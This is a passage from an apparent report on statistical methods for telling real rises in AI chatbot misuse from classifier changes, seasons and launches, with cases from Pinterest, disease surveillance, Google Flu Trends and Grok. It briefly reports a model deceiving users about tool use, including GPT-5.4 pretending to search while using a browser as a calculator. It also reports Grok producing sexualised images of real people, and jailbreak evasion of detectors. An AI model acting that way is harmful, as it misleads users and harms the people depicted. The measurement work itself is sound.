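False positives can also make a real rise look smaller. If misuse doubled to 0.20% of conversations and the error rates stayed at their month 1 values, the measured rate would go from 0.13% to 0.21%, a rise of about 60%.

Solving the equation for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

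In month 1 this is (0.13% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or 0.10%. In month 2, with the new false positive rate, it is again 0.10%. But if the company keeps using the old false positive rate in month 2, the formula gives 0.16%. This creates a false rise of 62%, compared with 38% in the uncorrected figures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can be badly misleading. Fiedler used an AI judge to mark two language models' answers to biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and correcting both with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the resulting range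 was too wide to be useful. The same problem can arise when comparing two months of misuse data, so each month needs its own error rates.

### How well a company can know the error rates

The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

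Misuse is far rarer than HIV was in that survey, so the problem is worse. In a sample of 10,000 harmless conversations, the example classifier would flag about 5 in month 1 and 10 in month 2, a gap that could easily be chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two classes. With the example's error rates, the rule requires dozens of labelled harmless conversations for every labelled case of misuse.

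Checking a random sample of the flagged conversations by hand takes less work. In month 1, 62% of flags are real misuse, against 44% in month 2, and reading a few hundred per month would be enough to reveal the difference. Multiplying the measured rate by the share of flags confirmed as misuse gives 0.08% in both months, so the apparent rise disappears. This check can't measure sensitivity, though, because the 200 cases the classifier missed are scattered among almost a million unflagged conversations, about one in every 5,000.

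Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. If the company believes that the false positive rate is 0.05% but measures a flag rate of 0.04%, the estimated prevalence is negative. Edwards and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the error rates are wrong or don't apply to the new data.

No formula can correct the results of a classifier that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught about one in five of the faults overall, but in one set of conversations it flagged nothing even though there were faults. If a judge with that overall sensitivity flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be somewhere between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough guide, because the sensitivity wasn't measured per conversation.

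### Two assumptions that give different trends

Labelling a fresh sample every month is expensive, so analysts often label one sample and carry something over from it to later months. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain what they can carry over. Most classifiers give each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and an analyst can assume one of two things about these scores:

- *Fixed meaning*: a given score means the same thing in both periods. If 40% of conversations with a score of 0.7 were misuse in January, then 40% of those with a score of 0.7 are misuse in June. The analyst adds up these probabilities over all of June's conversations.
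- *Fixed distribution*: misuse produces the same spread of scores in both periods, and so do harmless conversations. The analyst looks for the mixture of January's two spreads that best matches June's scores. The Rogan-Gladen correction is a simple version of this, with only two possible scores, flagged and not flagged.

The fixed-meaning assumption is that 62% of flagged conversations and 0.02% of unflagged ones are misuse in both months of the earlier example. The table compares the results.

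| Method | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measured rate | 0.13% | 0.18% | +38% |
| Fixed meaning | 0.10% | 0.13% | +31% |
| Fixed distribution | 0.10% | 0.16% | +62% |
| Error rates measured again in month 2 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |

Both assumptions give a false rise here, because the change was in the classifier. Their results also differ by a factor of two on the same data, because assuming a fixed meaning shrinks any change in the scores, while assuming a fixed distribution amplifies it.

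Wu and Resnick link the choice between fixed distribution and fixed meaning to cause and effect. A disease causes symptoms, so the symptoms of the sick should look much the same when more people fall ill, which favours fixed distribution. The words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which favours fixed meaning, although that assumption can fail if different kinds of comments share a score and their proportions change. Chatbot misuse fits both descriptions, because a fraudster's intent leads to the wording of a request, and a reviewer uses that wording to judge whether the request breaks the rules.

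Wu and Resnick simulated data in which they knew the true prevalence and which property had stayed fixed, to measure how much error a wrong choice causes.

| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate under fixed meaning | Estimate under fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Distribution | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Meaning | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
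| Meaning | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

The right assumption worked even with a weak classifier. The wrong assumption added a few points of error with a strong classifier and made the estimate useless with a weak one.

Wu and Resnick then estimated the share of toxic comments under news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for each week of 2022. Their classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. They had crowdworkers label about 3,460 comments from August 2021, then extrapolated to the later weeks. The raw scores greatly overstated toxicity on all three platforms. Their main estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter/X and 7.8% for Reddit, but the order depended partly on the assumption. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X had a higher estimated share than Reddit under fixed meaning and a lower one under fixed distribution.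 The gap between the two methods was much larger than the sampling error, so a confidence interval based on sampling alone would have made the estimates look more certain than they were.

In May 2022, Perspective API began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick scored their labelled comments with both versions and fitted a new curve for the later one. Estimated toxicity still fell sharply as soon as the classifier changed when they assumed fixed distribution, but barely moved when they assumed fixed meaning. Users' behaviour is unlikely to have changed so suddenly, so Wu and Resnick considered fixed meaning the better assumption for this task.

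That result may not hold for other data. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true rate changed while the judge's error rates stayed the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction remained accurate, but a method that assumed the judge's outputs kept the same meaning did not. Wu and Resnick suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. Labelling a second sample from a later month is a more direct test, because it shows which property stayed the same. People who misuse AI change their wording to avoid detection, so I wouldn't trust either assumption for long without such a sample.

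### Pinterest's daily sample

A company can avoid much of this by labelling a random sample of its traffic every day, but the sample will contain very little misuse. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe this problem at Facebook, where some violations made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items. Reviewers labelled about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days they found no violations. Facebook therefore pooled up to 30 days of labels and reported an upper bound that the true prevalence should exceed only 2.5% of the time. A longer window gives a steadier figure but smooths out the sudden spikes that a safety team wants to see.

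Pinterest's system gets more out of each label by sampling risky items more often and then correcting for having done so. Dobi and colleagues describe the daily routine for each policy:

1. Give every item that anyone saw that day a weight. In production this is the number of views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, with a small amount added to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one.
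2. Draw between 10,000 and 100,000 items, with chances proportional to the weights.
3. Have a language model label each item from its images, text and the written policy. The model returns a label, a short reason and its confidence.
4. Reweight the labels to represent all views.
5. Calculate a 95% confidence interval, and alert the person on duty if the weekly average has moved by more than chance would explain.

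The estimate is the earlier prevalence formula, with each sampled item's terms divided by q_i, its chance of selection:

θ = Σ (C_i × Y_i / q_i) / Σ (C_i / q_i)

where both sums run over the sampled items. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much.

The same idea works for a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 of a day's million conversations are misuse, and 900 of those are among the 10,000 with the highest risk scores. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 cases of misuse, which gives a typical error of about 32%. If the company draws 5,000 conversations from the high-risk group and 5,000 from the rest, it finds about 450 cases in the high-risk group, each of which counts as 2. It finds a case in the rest every other day on average, and each of those counts as 198. The typical error falls to about 14%, nearly all of it from the rare cases found outside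 the high-risk group.

At Pinterest, weighting the sample by a risk score increased the share of violations in it by 6 to 11 times. Pinterest can usually detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's prevalence. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise, because a few items with very large weights dominate it. In a simulation, weights that relied very heavily on the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as the recommended weights did.

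For trend reports, it matters more that the risk score affects only the precision of the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores much less accurate, the estimate moved by less than 0.3%, but the confidence interval widened by 63%.

The language model that labels the sample can still be wrong, so it must do well enough on a *gold set*, a collection of items that policy experts have labelled, before Pinterest launches a metric. After launch, human reviewers check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest repeats the test on new gold sets. These checks matter whenever the labeller changes. In one policy area, one AI model found 14 percentage points less of the violating content than a single human reviewer, and another found 4 points more, so switching between them could have looked like a large change in user behaviour.

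Pinterest normally shows the labeller's uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when false positives reach about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. In the first month of the earlier example, false positives were 38% of the measured rate, so the correction would have applied under this rule.

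Because labelling errors tend to inflate estimates of rare violations, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have checked it. They first run the labeller again on the same items. They also resample the day's data to see whether a few heavily weighted items account for the rise, and send the most influential ones to policy experts. If the labeller was at fault, they measure its error rates again, apply the correction and recalculate the affected days. If the items do break the rules, the experts may have found a new kind of abuse. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, changes in labelling decisions and in the topics people post about cause more daily variation than sampling error does, so a larger sample wouldn't help.

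Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential. Outsiders can check the method on simulated data, but not the trends it has produced.

### What carries over to private conversations

Most of the statistics apply unchanged to a chatbot. Usually only one person sees a conversation, so the formula doesn't need the number of views, and the company can sample by risk score alone. Gold sets and the routine for checking spikes would work as they do at Pinterest.

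AI misuse is harder to label than prohibited images, which reviewers can often recognize from the image alone. A request for a convincing fake bank email could come from a criminal or from someone training bank staff. A person can also spread a harmful task over several conversations that each look innocent. Experts will disagree about more of the gold set, and more sampling won't resolve cases that depend on what the user meant to do.

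The labeller may also share the classifier's blind spots. Pinterest keeps its labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules, but an AI company may build both from its own models. Anthropic builds its classifiers this way. Disguised misuse that gets past one may then get past the other, and the sample would seem to confirm a flag count that missed the same misuse. Labels from human experts or another company's model would be a better check.

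Privacy is the largest difference between Pinterest and a chatbot company. Pinterest's reviewers look at posts, while a chatbot company's reviewers would read private messages, and weighted sampling would steer them towards the most sensitive ones. Having a language model do most of the labelling reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it, since people still have to check its labels. Pinterest also uses these labels only for measurement, never to punish users. A chatbot company might find that rule hard to keep if a reviewer came across a plan for an attack.

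A company can only sample the conversations it stores. If it keeps no record of some business customers' conversations, its estimate doesn't cover them, and a shift of traffic towards those customers could look like a change in the prevalence of misuse. When a policy changes, Pinterest relabels old content so that its figures stay comparable, but a company that deletes conversations after a month can't relabel those from last year.

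### The frozen classifier and how it ages

A *frozen classifier* is one fixed version of a detector that a company runs on both old and new traffic. It costs much less than labelling a sample every day, and it isolates the detection effect, which is the part of any rise or fall in measured misuse that comes from the company's changes to its detector.

Suppose the old version of a classifier flagged 0.13% of conversations in January, and its replacement flags 0.18% in February. The company can't tell from these two figures how much of the rise comes from the new classifier, so it also runs the old one on February's traffic and gets 0.14%. Of the rise of 0.05 percentage points, 0.01 comes from the traffic and 0.04 from the new classifier.

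The alternative is to run the new version on stored conversations from January. Either way, the same version has to score both months, because a different version can change the results even when the text is the same. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored text that language models had written for HELM, a public benchmark, using the then-current version of Perspective API, and the ranking of the models by toxicity changed.

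A frozen classifier's error rates can still change because they also depend on what people write. For example, a burst of curious questions after a news event can raise its false positive rate. Changes in language can also cause errors. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which once meant only ham in Britain and became a political insult. A detector trained only on the older meaning will miss the insult.

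Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most scored worse over time at identifying hateful posts. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But this score also falls when hateful posts become rarer. Judging by the scores of a model that never correctly identified a hateful post, the hateful share of the sample fell from about half to about 30%. If GPT-4o's error rates had stayed the same, that change would have lowered its score to about 0.63, so most of the drop may be due to the change in the sample.

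Their other experiment better isolates the effect of new words. They took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a newer word of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10% of the sentences. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful vocabulary over more than a century, also cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data.

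Deliberate evasion can make a detector less accurate within months. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of attempts to get around chatbots' safeguards. The share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

If a frozen classifier's sensitivity falls while misuse stays constant, it shows a decline that never happened. It is therefore safest over short periods, such as the weeks around an upgrade. For a longer series, the company can regularly label a small fresh sample to remeasure the error rates. When the old version becomes too inaccurate, the company can freeze a newer one and run both on the same traffic for a month or two, so readers can see how much of the change comes from the switch.

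A company also needs control over the classifier it wants to freeze. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Anyone who has built a series on it will have to rescore the old text with a different classifier, if they still have the text.

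## Telling a season, an event or a product launch from a trend

The number of flags goes up and down even when the classifier stays the same, because people use chatbots differently at weekends, in school holidays and after big news stories. Before a company can call a rise a trend, it has to know what is normal for that time of the week and year. If the rise is larger than normal, the company still has to find the cause.

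Suppose a company usually gets 200 flags a week, with 32 on each weekday and 20 on each weekend day. Flags then rise by 60% every Monday even if misuse isn't growing. Comparing whole weeks removes this cycle. The yearly cycle takes longer to learn. In a company's first September, a rise could come from returning students or from growing misuse, and the company needs a second September to begin to tell which. The dates of Easter, Ramadan and Lunar New Year also change from year to year, and school terms differ between countries, so each large country may need its own calendar.

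A season can push the count and the rate in opposite directions. If the company has 2 million conversations and 200 flags a week, its rate is 1.0 flags per 10,000 conversations. In July, when students stop asking for homework help, weekly conversations fall to 1.4 million and flags to 182. The count is down 9%, but the rate is up 30%, to 1.3 per 10,000.

### Control charts and CUSUM

The physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to distinguish faults from ordinary variation in factory output. The analyst plots each week's count and draws an alarm line, usually three standard deviations above the average. If flags arrive independently at a constant average rate, weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With an average of 200 flags a week, the standard deviation is √200, or about 14, and the alarm line is at 242. A week's count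 would exceed that line by chance about once a decade.

Misuse flags are rarely independent, because one scammer can set off dozens in an afternoon. Suppose an average of 50 accounts a week produce four flags each. The average is 200 flags a week, but the standard deviation is 28, twice what it would be if the flags were independent, so the alarm line should be at 285 instead of 242. A company that kept its line at 242 would get a false alarm about every 15 weeks.

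Real misuse can be more concentrated than that. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined public conversations from February and March 2026 with Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. It confirmed 1,526 cases in which someone asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made one. These came from 839 users, and the nine most active made a fifth of the requests. The sample averaged about 1,350 image conversations and 41 cases a day, so a Poisson chart would put the alarm line near 4.5% of conversations. On one day the share was slightly above 6%. A few busy accounts could cause such a peak while everybody else behaved as usual. A company can allow for this by measuring the variation in its own past weeks instead of assuming a Poisson distribution, and by charting the number of flagged accounts next to the number of flags.

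Because a control chart judges each week separately, it is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. If the average goes from 200 to 220, a weekly count will cross the line at 242 only about once in 15 weeks. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is this week's count, μ is the expected count and k is an allowance, usually half of the rise the company wants to detect. For a rise of 20, k is 10, so only flags beyond 210 add to the running total S. A week with fewer than 210 flags lowers S, but never below zero. A limit of 50 for S gives about as few false alarms as the line at 242.

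| Week | Flags | Flags minus 210 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 224 | 14 | 19 |
| 3 | 206 | −4 | 15 |
| 4 | 229 | 19 | 34 |
| 5 | 221 | 11 | 45 |
| 6 | 218 | 8 | 53 |

The alarm comes in week 6, although no weekly count came close to 242. Six weeks is about the average delay for a rise of this size. But a CUSUM detects ordinary user growth just as easily. If the company keeps μ at 200 while its user base grows, the running total will eventually cross any limit, so μ should be updated each week to the count expected for that week.

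### The cost of watching many series

A company that tests 20 categories of misuse at the 5% level every week should expect an average of one false alarm a week. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is 64%. Splitting each category by ten countries makes 200 series and raises the expected number of false alarms to ten a week. The same calculation applies to Pinterest's weekly alerts, which cover multiple policies and segments.

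The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 categories is then tested at the 0.25% level, and only about one week in 20 has any false alarm. But the company also misses more of the smaller real rises. It can still catch some of them by choosing a few categories in advance for a looser test, such as those where a missed rise would do the most harm.

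Disease surveillance has the same problem on a larger scale. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) uses weekly counts of more than 2,000 diseases in England and Wales. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, that many series would produce about ten false alarms a week.

### Seasonal thresholds from disease surveillance

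British health officials have used an automatic alarm system for these counts since the early 1990s. Its current version is the flexible Farrington algorithm. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, describe how it works:

1. Fit a model to the past five years of weekly counts: log μ_t = θ + βt + δ_j. The expected count μ_t depends on a starting level θ, a trend β and a seasonal term δ_j, which takes one of ten values over the year.
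2. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak does not raise this year's threshold.
3. Calculate the expected count μ for the current week, and a threshold U that chance should exceed only 0.5% of the time. The calculation allows for more variation than a Poisson distribution has.
4. Score the actual count y as (y − μ) / (U − μ), and raise an alarm if the score is 1 or more.

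If the algorithm predicts 200 flags for a week in October and sets the threshold at 280, a count of 260 scores 0.75 and raises no alarm. For Christmas week it might predict 120 and set the threshold at 180, so the same count would score 2.3 and raise one. When several alarms arrive together, staff can also use the scores to start with the largest departures.

Such a system is hard to test on real data because nobody knows when all the real outbreaks happened. Enki and colleagues separated each disease's history into a baseline and a series of outbreaks, moved one of the two forward by 12 months, and recombined them. This gave them realistic data with outbreaks on known dates. A company could do the same with past fraud campaigns to see how many its alarms would catch, and how soon.

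The main obstacle for AI companies is the requirement for five years of data. Even ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has only four years of history, and its users and features have changed greatly in that time. Even when more years of data are available, *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against adding them to the Farrington model, because data collection changes in the long run.

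Simms and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2020, when there was no Covid-19 data from earlier years. They built a daily version for 316 local areas of England that uses only six weeks of data, ending two weeks before the current day. It replaces the seasonal term with one for the day of the week. An area got a red rating if its cases crossed the threshold on at least two of the past 14 days, or were above the expected number on at least 12 of them. Forecasts from so little data become inaccurate quickly. When areas averaged 216 cases a day, the typical error was about 40 cases a day for forecasts one day ahead and 103 for two weeks ahead. Six weeks of data also can't reveal a yearly pattern. Reported cases fell sharply at Christmas, as they do in most disease surveillance, and a baseline that includes such a dip can make an ordinary January look like an outbreak.

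At first the system also adjusted for the number of tests. In March 2021, secondary schools reopened and pupils began regular testing, so the number of tests rose sharply and the share of positive results fell. About a week later testing declined again, the share rose, and more areas turned red. When Simms and colleagues stopped adjusting for tests, one area's rating went from red to green. They dropped the adjustment everywhere because health officials cared most about case numbers. Harmless conversations affect a misuse rate as negative tests affected the share of positive results, and the summer homework example shows the same false alarm. A company that charts both the count and the rate can at least see when they diverge.

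### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. It was meant to predict the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which takes longer to compile. By February 2013 it was predicting more than double that share, a failure that Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) examined in *The Parable of Google Flu*. In a separate summary, Lazer wrote that the estimates were 130% too high at that winter's peak and had been much too high for three years.

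One common explanation is that heavy news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. A search can come from a sick person or a worried reader, and the share of each changes when flu is in the news. Questions to a chatbot about poisons are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Lazer and colleagues found that the system's operators could have largely fixed it by combining its estimates with the official figures, which were late but more reliable, and recalibrating it as new figures came in. An AI company can correct its daily flag count in the same way, using a monthly sample that experts have labelled.

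### A step or a slope at a known date

When a rise follows a launch, the obvious comparison is the average before and after. An interrupted time series improves on this by extending the old trend past the launch date:

y_t = a + b × t + c × D_t + d × (t − T) × D_t

Here y_t is the count in week t, T is the launch week, and D_t is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. Before the launch, the level is a and the slope is b. At the launch, the level immediately jumps by c and the slope changes by d.

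Suppose flags rise by 2 a week and reach 240 in week 20. A feature launches in week 21, when the old trend would have given 242 flags. The actual count is 282, and flags then rise by 5 a week. The step is 40 flags, and the slope increases by 3 flags a week. The average for the ten weeks starting with the launch is about 74 higher than for the ten weeks before it, but the old trend alone would have raised it by 20.

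A sudden jump suggests a cause that acts at once, such as a new feature or a detector upgrade, while a gradual rise suggests something that spreads, such as a trick that users learn from each other. *Who's in Charge?* applied this kind of reasoning to the gradual rise in Claude data around June 2025.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the launch, and that nothing else changed at the same time. The second condition often fails at AI companies. If a company improves its detectors for a launch, as Anthropic did for its computer-use tool, a jump in flags could come from the launch or from the better detectors. A frozen classifier removes that problem, but it can't separate the effect of the launch from the effect of students returning in September or of news coverage about the launch. Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, which makes ordinary confidence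 intervals too narrow.

### Comparing regions or products

If the company launches a product in one place first, it can use another place to estimate what would have happened without the launch, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if an image editor launches in Canada in March and in Britain in June, the company can compare the change in misuse from February to April in Canada with the change in Britain over the same months.

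| Flags per 10,000 conversations | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Britain | 8 | 11 | 3 |

Flags rose by 3 in Britain, which did not have the editor, so the estimated effect in Canada is 6 − 3 = 3. This assumes that flags would have risen by the same number in both countries without the launch. If they would have risen by the same percentage instead, Canada would have reached 13.75, and the effect is only 2.25. The company should choose one of these assumptions before it sees the results, and check that it held in the months before the launch. It should also choose a comparison country with a similar calendar. Australia would be a poor comparison for Canada because its school year starts around the end of January.

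The comparison also assumes that a launch in one country doesn't affect misuse in the other. If British abusers open Canadian accounts to get the editor, flags rise in Canada and fall in Britain, and the calculation counts the move twice. If Britons copy new techniques from Canada, the British rate rises and the effect looks too small. Comparing products has the same weakness, since abusers can switch between them.

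### Randomised launches and the numbers they need

A company can avoid having to assume parallel trends by choosing at random which accounts get the feature first. Seasons, news and detector upgrades then affect both groups equally, apart from chance differences. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, not only those who tried the feature, because people who seek out a new image editor may differ from people who ignore it.

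A randomised test still requires that one group doesn't affect the other. An abuser with 20 accounts will probably find one that has the feature. A craze is even harder to test, because it may start only when everybody can join in. The classifier also has to work equally well on both groups' conversations, which is doubtful if the new feature makes images and the classifier was trained on text.

The biggest practical difficulty is that misuse is rare. If p_1 is the rate without the feature and p_2 the rate with it, each group needs about

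n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_1 + p_2) / (p_2 − p_1)²

conversations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. The table starts from 1.0 case per 10,000 conversations.

| Cases per 10,000 with the feature | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16.5 million |
| 1.2 | 4.3 million |
| 1.5 | 780,000 |
| 2.0 | 235,000 |

To detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 cases per 10,000 conversations, the company needs 4.3 million conversations in each group, with about 430 cases in the first and 520 in the second. This assumes a perfect classifier and independent conversations. If cases come in groups of four, each from a single account, the company needs about 17 million conversations per group. If conversations are independent but the classifier is the imperfect one from the earlier example, which catches 80% of misuse and flags 0.05% of harmless conversations,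 it needs about 36 million, because false positives far outnumber the additional cases.

A small test before launch can rule out a doubling of misuse but not a 20% rise. A staged launch helps because each stage adds data while limiting the harm a bad feature can do. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference raises the chance of a false alarm, so the company should set the dates of its checks in advance or use a stricter significance threshold for each one.

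### Replaying the same prompts on two models

A new model can also change a misuse metric without any change in users, if the metric counts harmful *answers*. The old model may have refused requests that the new one fulfils. To separate the two, the company can give both models the same prompts. Suppose it collects requests in January, before a model change, and in March, after it, and gets these rates of harmful answers per 10,000 conversations:

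| | January prompts | March prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 13 |
| New model | 12 | 15 |

The published rate rose from 10 to 15. The new model accounts for 2 points of that increase and the change in prompts for 3. In real data the two rows would rarely differ by the same amount in both columns, so the company would have to divide the remainder between the two causes, as with the interaction in Kitagawa's formula.

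OpenAI uses replay to predict how a model will behave after its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They covered 20 categories, some for forbidden content and others for misconduct by the model, such as deceiving users about the tools it had used. Across several releases of GPT-5 models, replay predicted the right direction of change 84% of the time when the real rate in a category later changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

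Replay's largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' prompts as well as on those from the time of GPT-5.2. Changing only the prompts changed no category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real service. A company that wants to use replay for a trend report should therefore first replay a model on its own recent traffic and check that the result matches the published rate.

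Williams and colleagues also found that a model's rates often changed a lot while it was in service. The median variation within a single model's time in service was greater than the median difference between successive models, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those periods. An analyst who compares rates before and after a model release could easily mistake some of this variation for the effect of the new model.

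Replay misses how users react to the model. If the new model refuses a request, the user may rephrase it until it works, and a single replayed answer doesn't capture that. Old prompts also can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist when the prompts were written. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Predictions from WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data.

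### The surge in Grok's image edits

At the end of 2025, X users began flooding Grok with requests to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day, about 14 times as many.

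It is harder to say whether the sexualised *share* of the images rose. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, but it also counted images of men and children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1, a period that includes days before and after the jump. Even if the share had been half all along, sexualised images would have increased from about 156,000 to 2.2 million because people made so many more images.

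Several possible causes occurred within about two weeks. In late December, X introduced a way to edit images directly on the site, according to the law firm Torkin Manes. On December 31, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok and owns X, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Requests to undress people had already been growing during December, and heavy news coverage followed in early January. X's head of product reported record engagement on the site that month.

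An interrupted time series of hourly counts would be a good start. A step within hours of Musk's posts would point to the publicity, and a step when the editing feature appeared would point to the feature. Users had been able to ask Grok's account to edit images since about April 2025, and it got a better image model in July, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The ability to edit images therefore can't explain the timing by itself. Publicity fits better, but daily totals can't rule out that the new feature made the craze possible. Conger and colleagues counted only images that Grok's account posted, which may leave out some that people made with the new feature.

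The obvious comparison group for a difference-in-differences analysis of Grok is other websites that make sexualized images. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok on January 5 and 6, against an average of 79 at the other top five sites. These counts show how large Grok had become, but comparing trends would require the same counts from early December. A surge at the other sites would mean that demand was rising everywhere, while a decline would suggest that some of Grok's requests may have come from their users.

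X could have measured the effect of the editing feature by giving it to a random set of accounts in December. This kind of misuse was so common that the test wouldn't have needed millions of conversations. But Grok posts its images publicly, so people without the feature would have seen the results and could have asked Grok's account for the same thing. Launching in randomly chosen countries would have reduced that problem. No launch design could have isolated the effect of Musk's posts, because users everywhere could see them at once.

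The decline is just as hard to explain. X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9, and announced on January 15 that it had blocked intimate images of real people. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14, which suggests that some safeguards were in place before the announcement. But the users had also changed, since verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. Comparing verified users before and after the limit would remove most of the effect of this change. Resubmitting December's requests in mid-January would have shown how many Grok refused by then, regardless of the change in users.

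Fontana and colleagues found sexualised images of real people in about 3% of the February and March conversations in which Grok made an image. Comparing that with Bouchaud's 53% from December would greatly exaggerate the decline. Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise, while Bouchaud counted anyone in minimal clothing, whatever the request. A fair comparison would apply one definition to both sets of images, but some are no longer online. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images for 1,436 of their 51,477 conversations.

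## What fraud detection has learned

Banks and payment companies were trying to tell worse behaviour from ordinary growth long before chatbots existed. Fraud figures change even when criminals do nothing different, because people make more card payments every year and switch payment methods, and because engineers keep updating the software that blocks suspicious payments. Fraud teams have found several ways to deal with this, and most of them also suit AI misuse, except where they depend on a victim complaining.

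### Fraud per euro spent

Criminals have more to steal when people pay more, so official reports divide fraud by the value of payments. OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from France's observatory for payment security, puts fraud on non-cash payments at €1.24 billion in 2025, up 3.8%. The value of those payments grew by 4.2%, so fraud per euro paid fell slightly. The number of fraudulent transactions fell by 7.6%, to 7.2 million, so the average theft grew by about 12%, to roughly €170.

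For single types of payment, the total and the rate can move in opposite directions.

| Payment type in France | Value of payments, 2024 to 2025 | Value of fraud, 2024 to 2025 | Fraud rate, 2024 | Fraud rate, 2025 |
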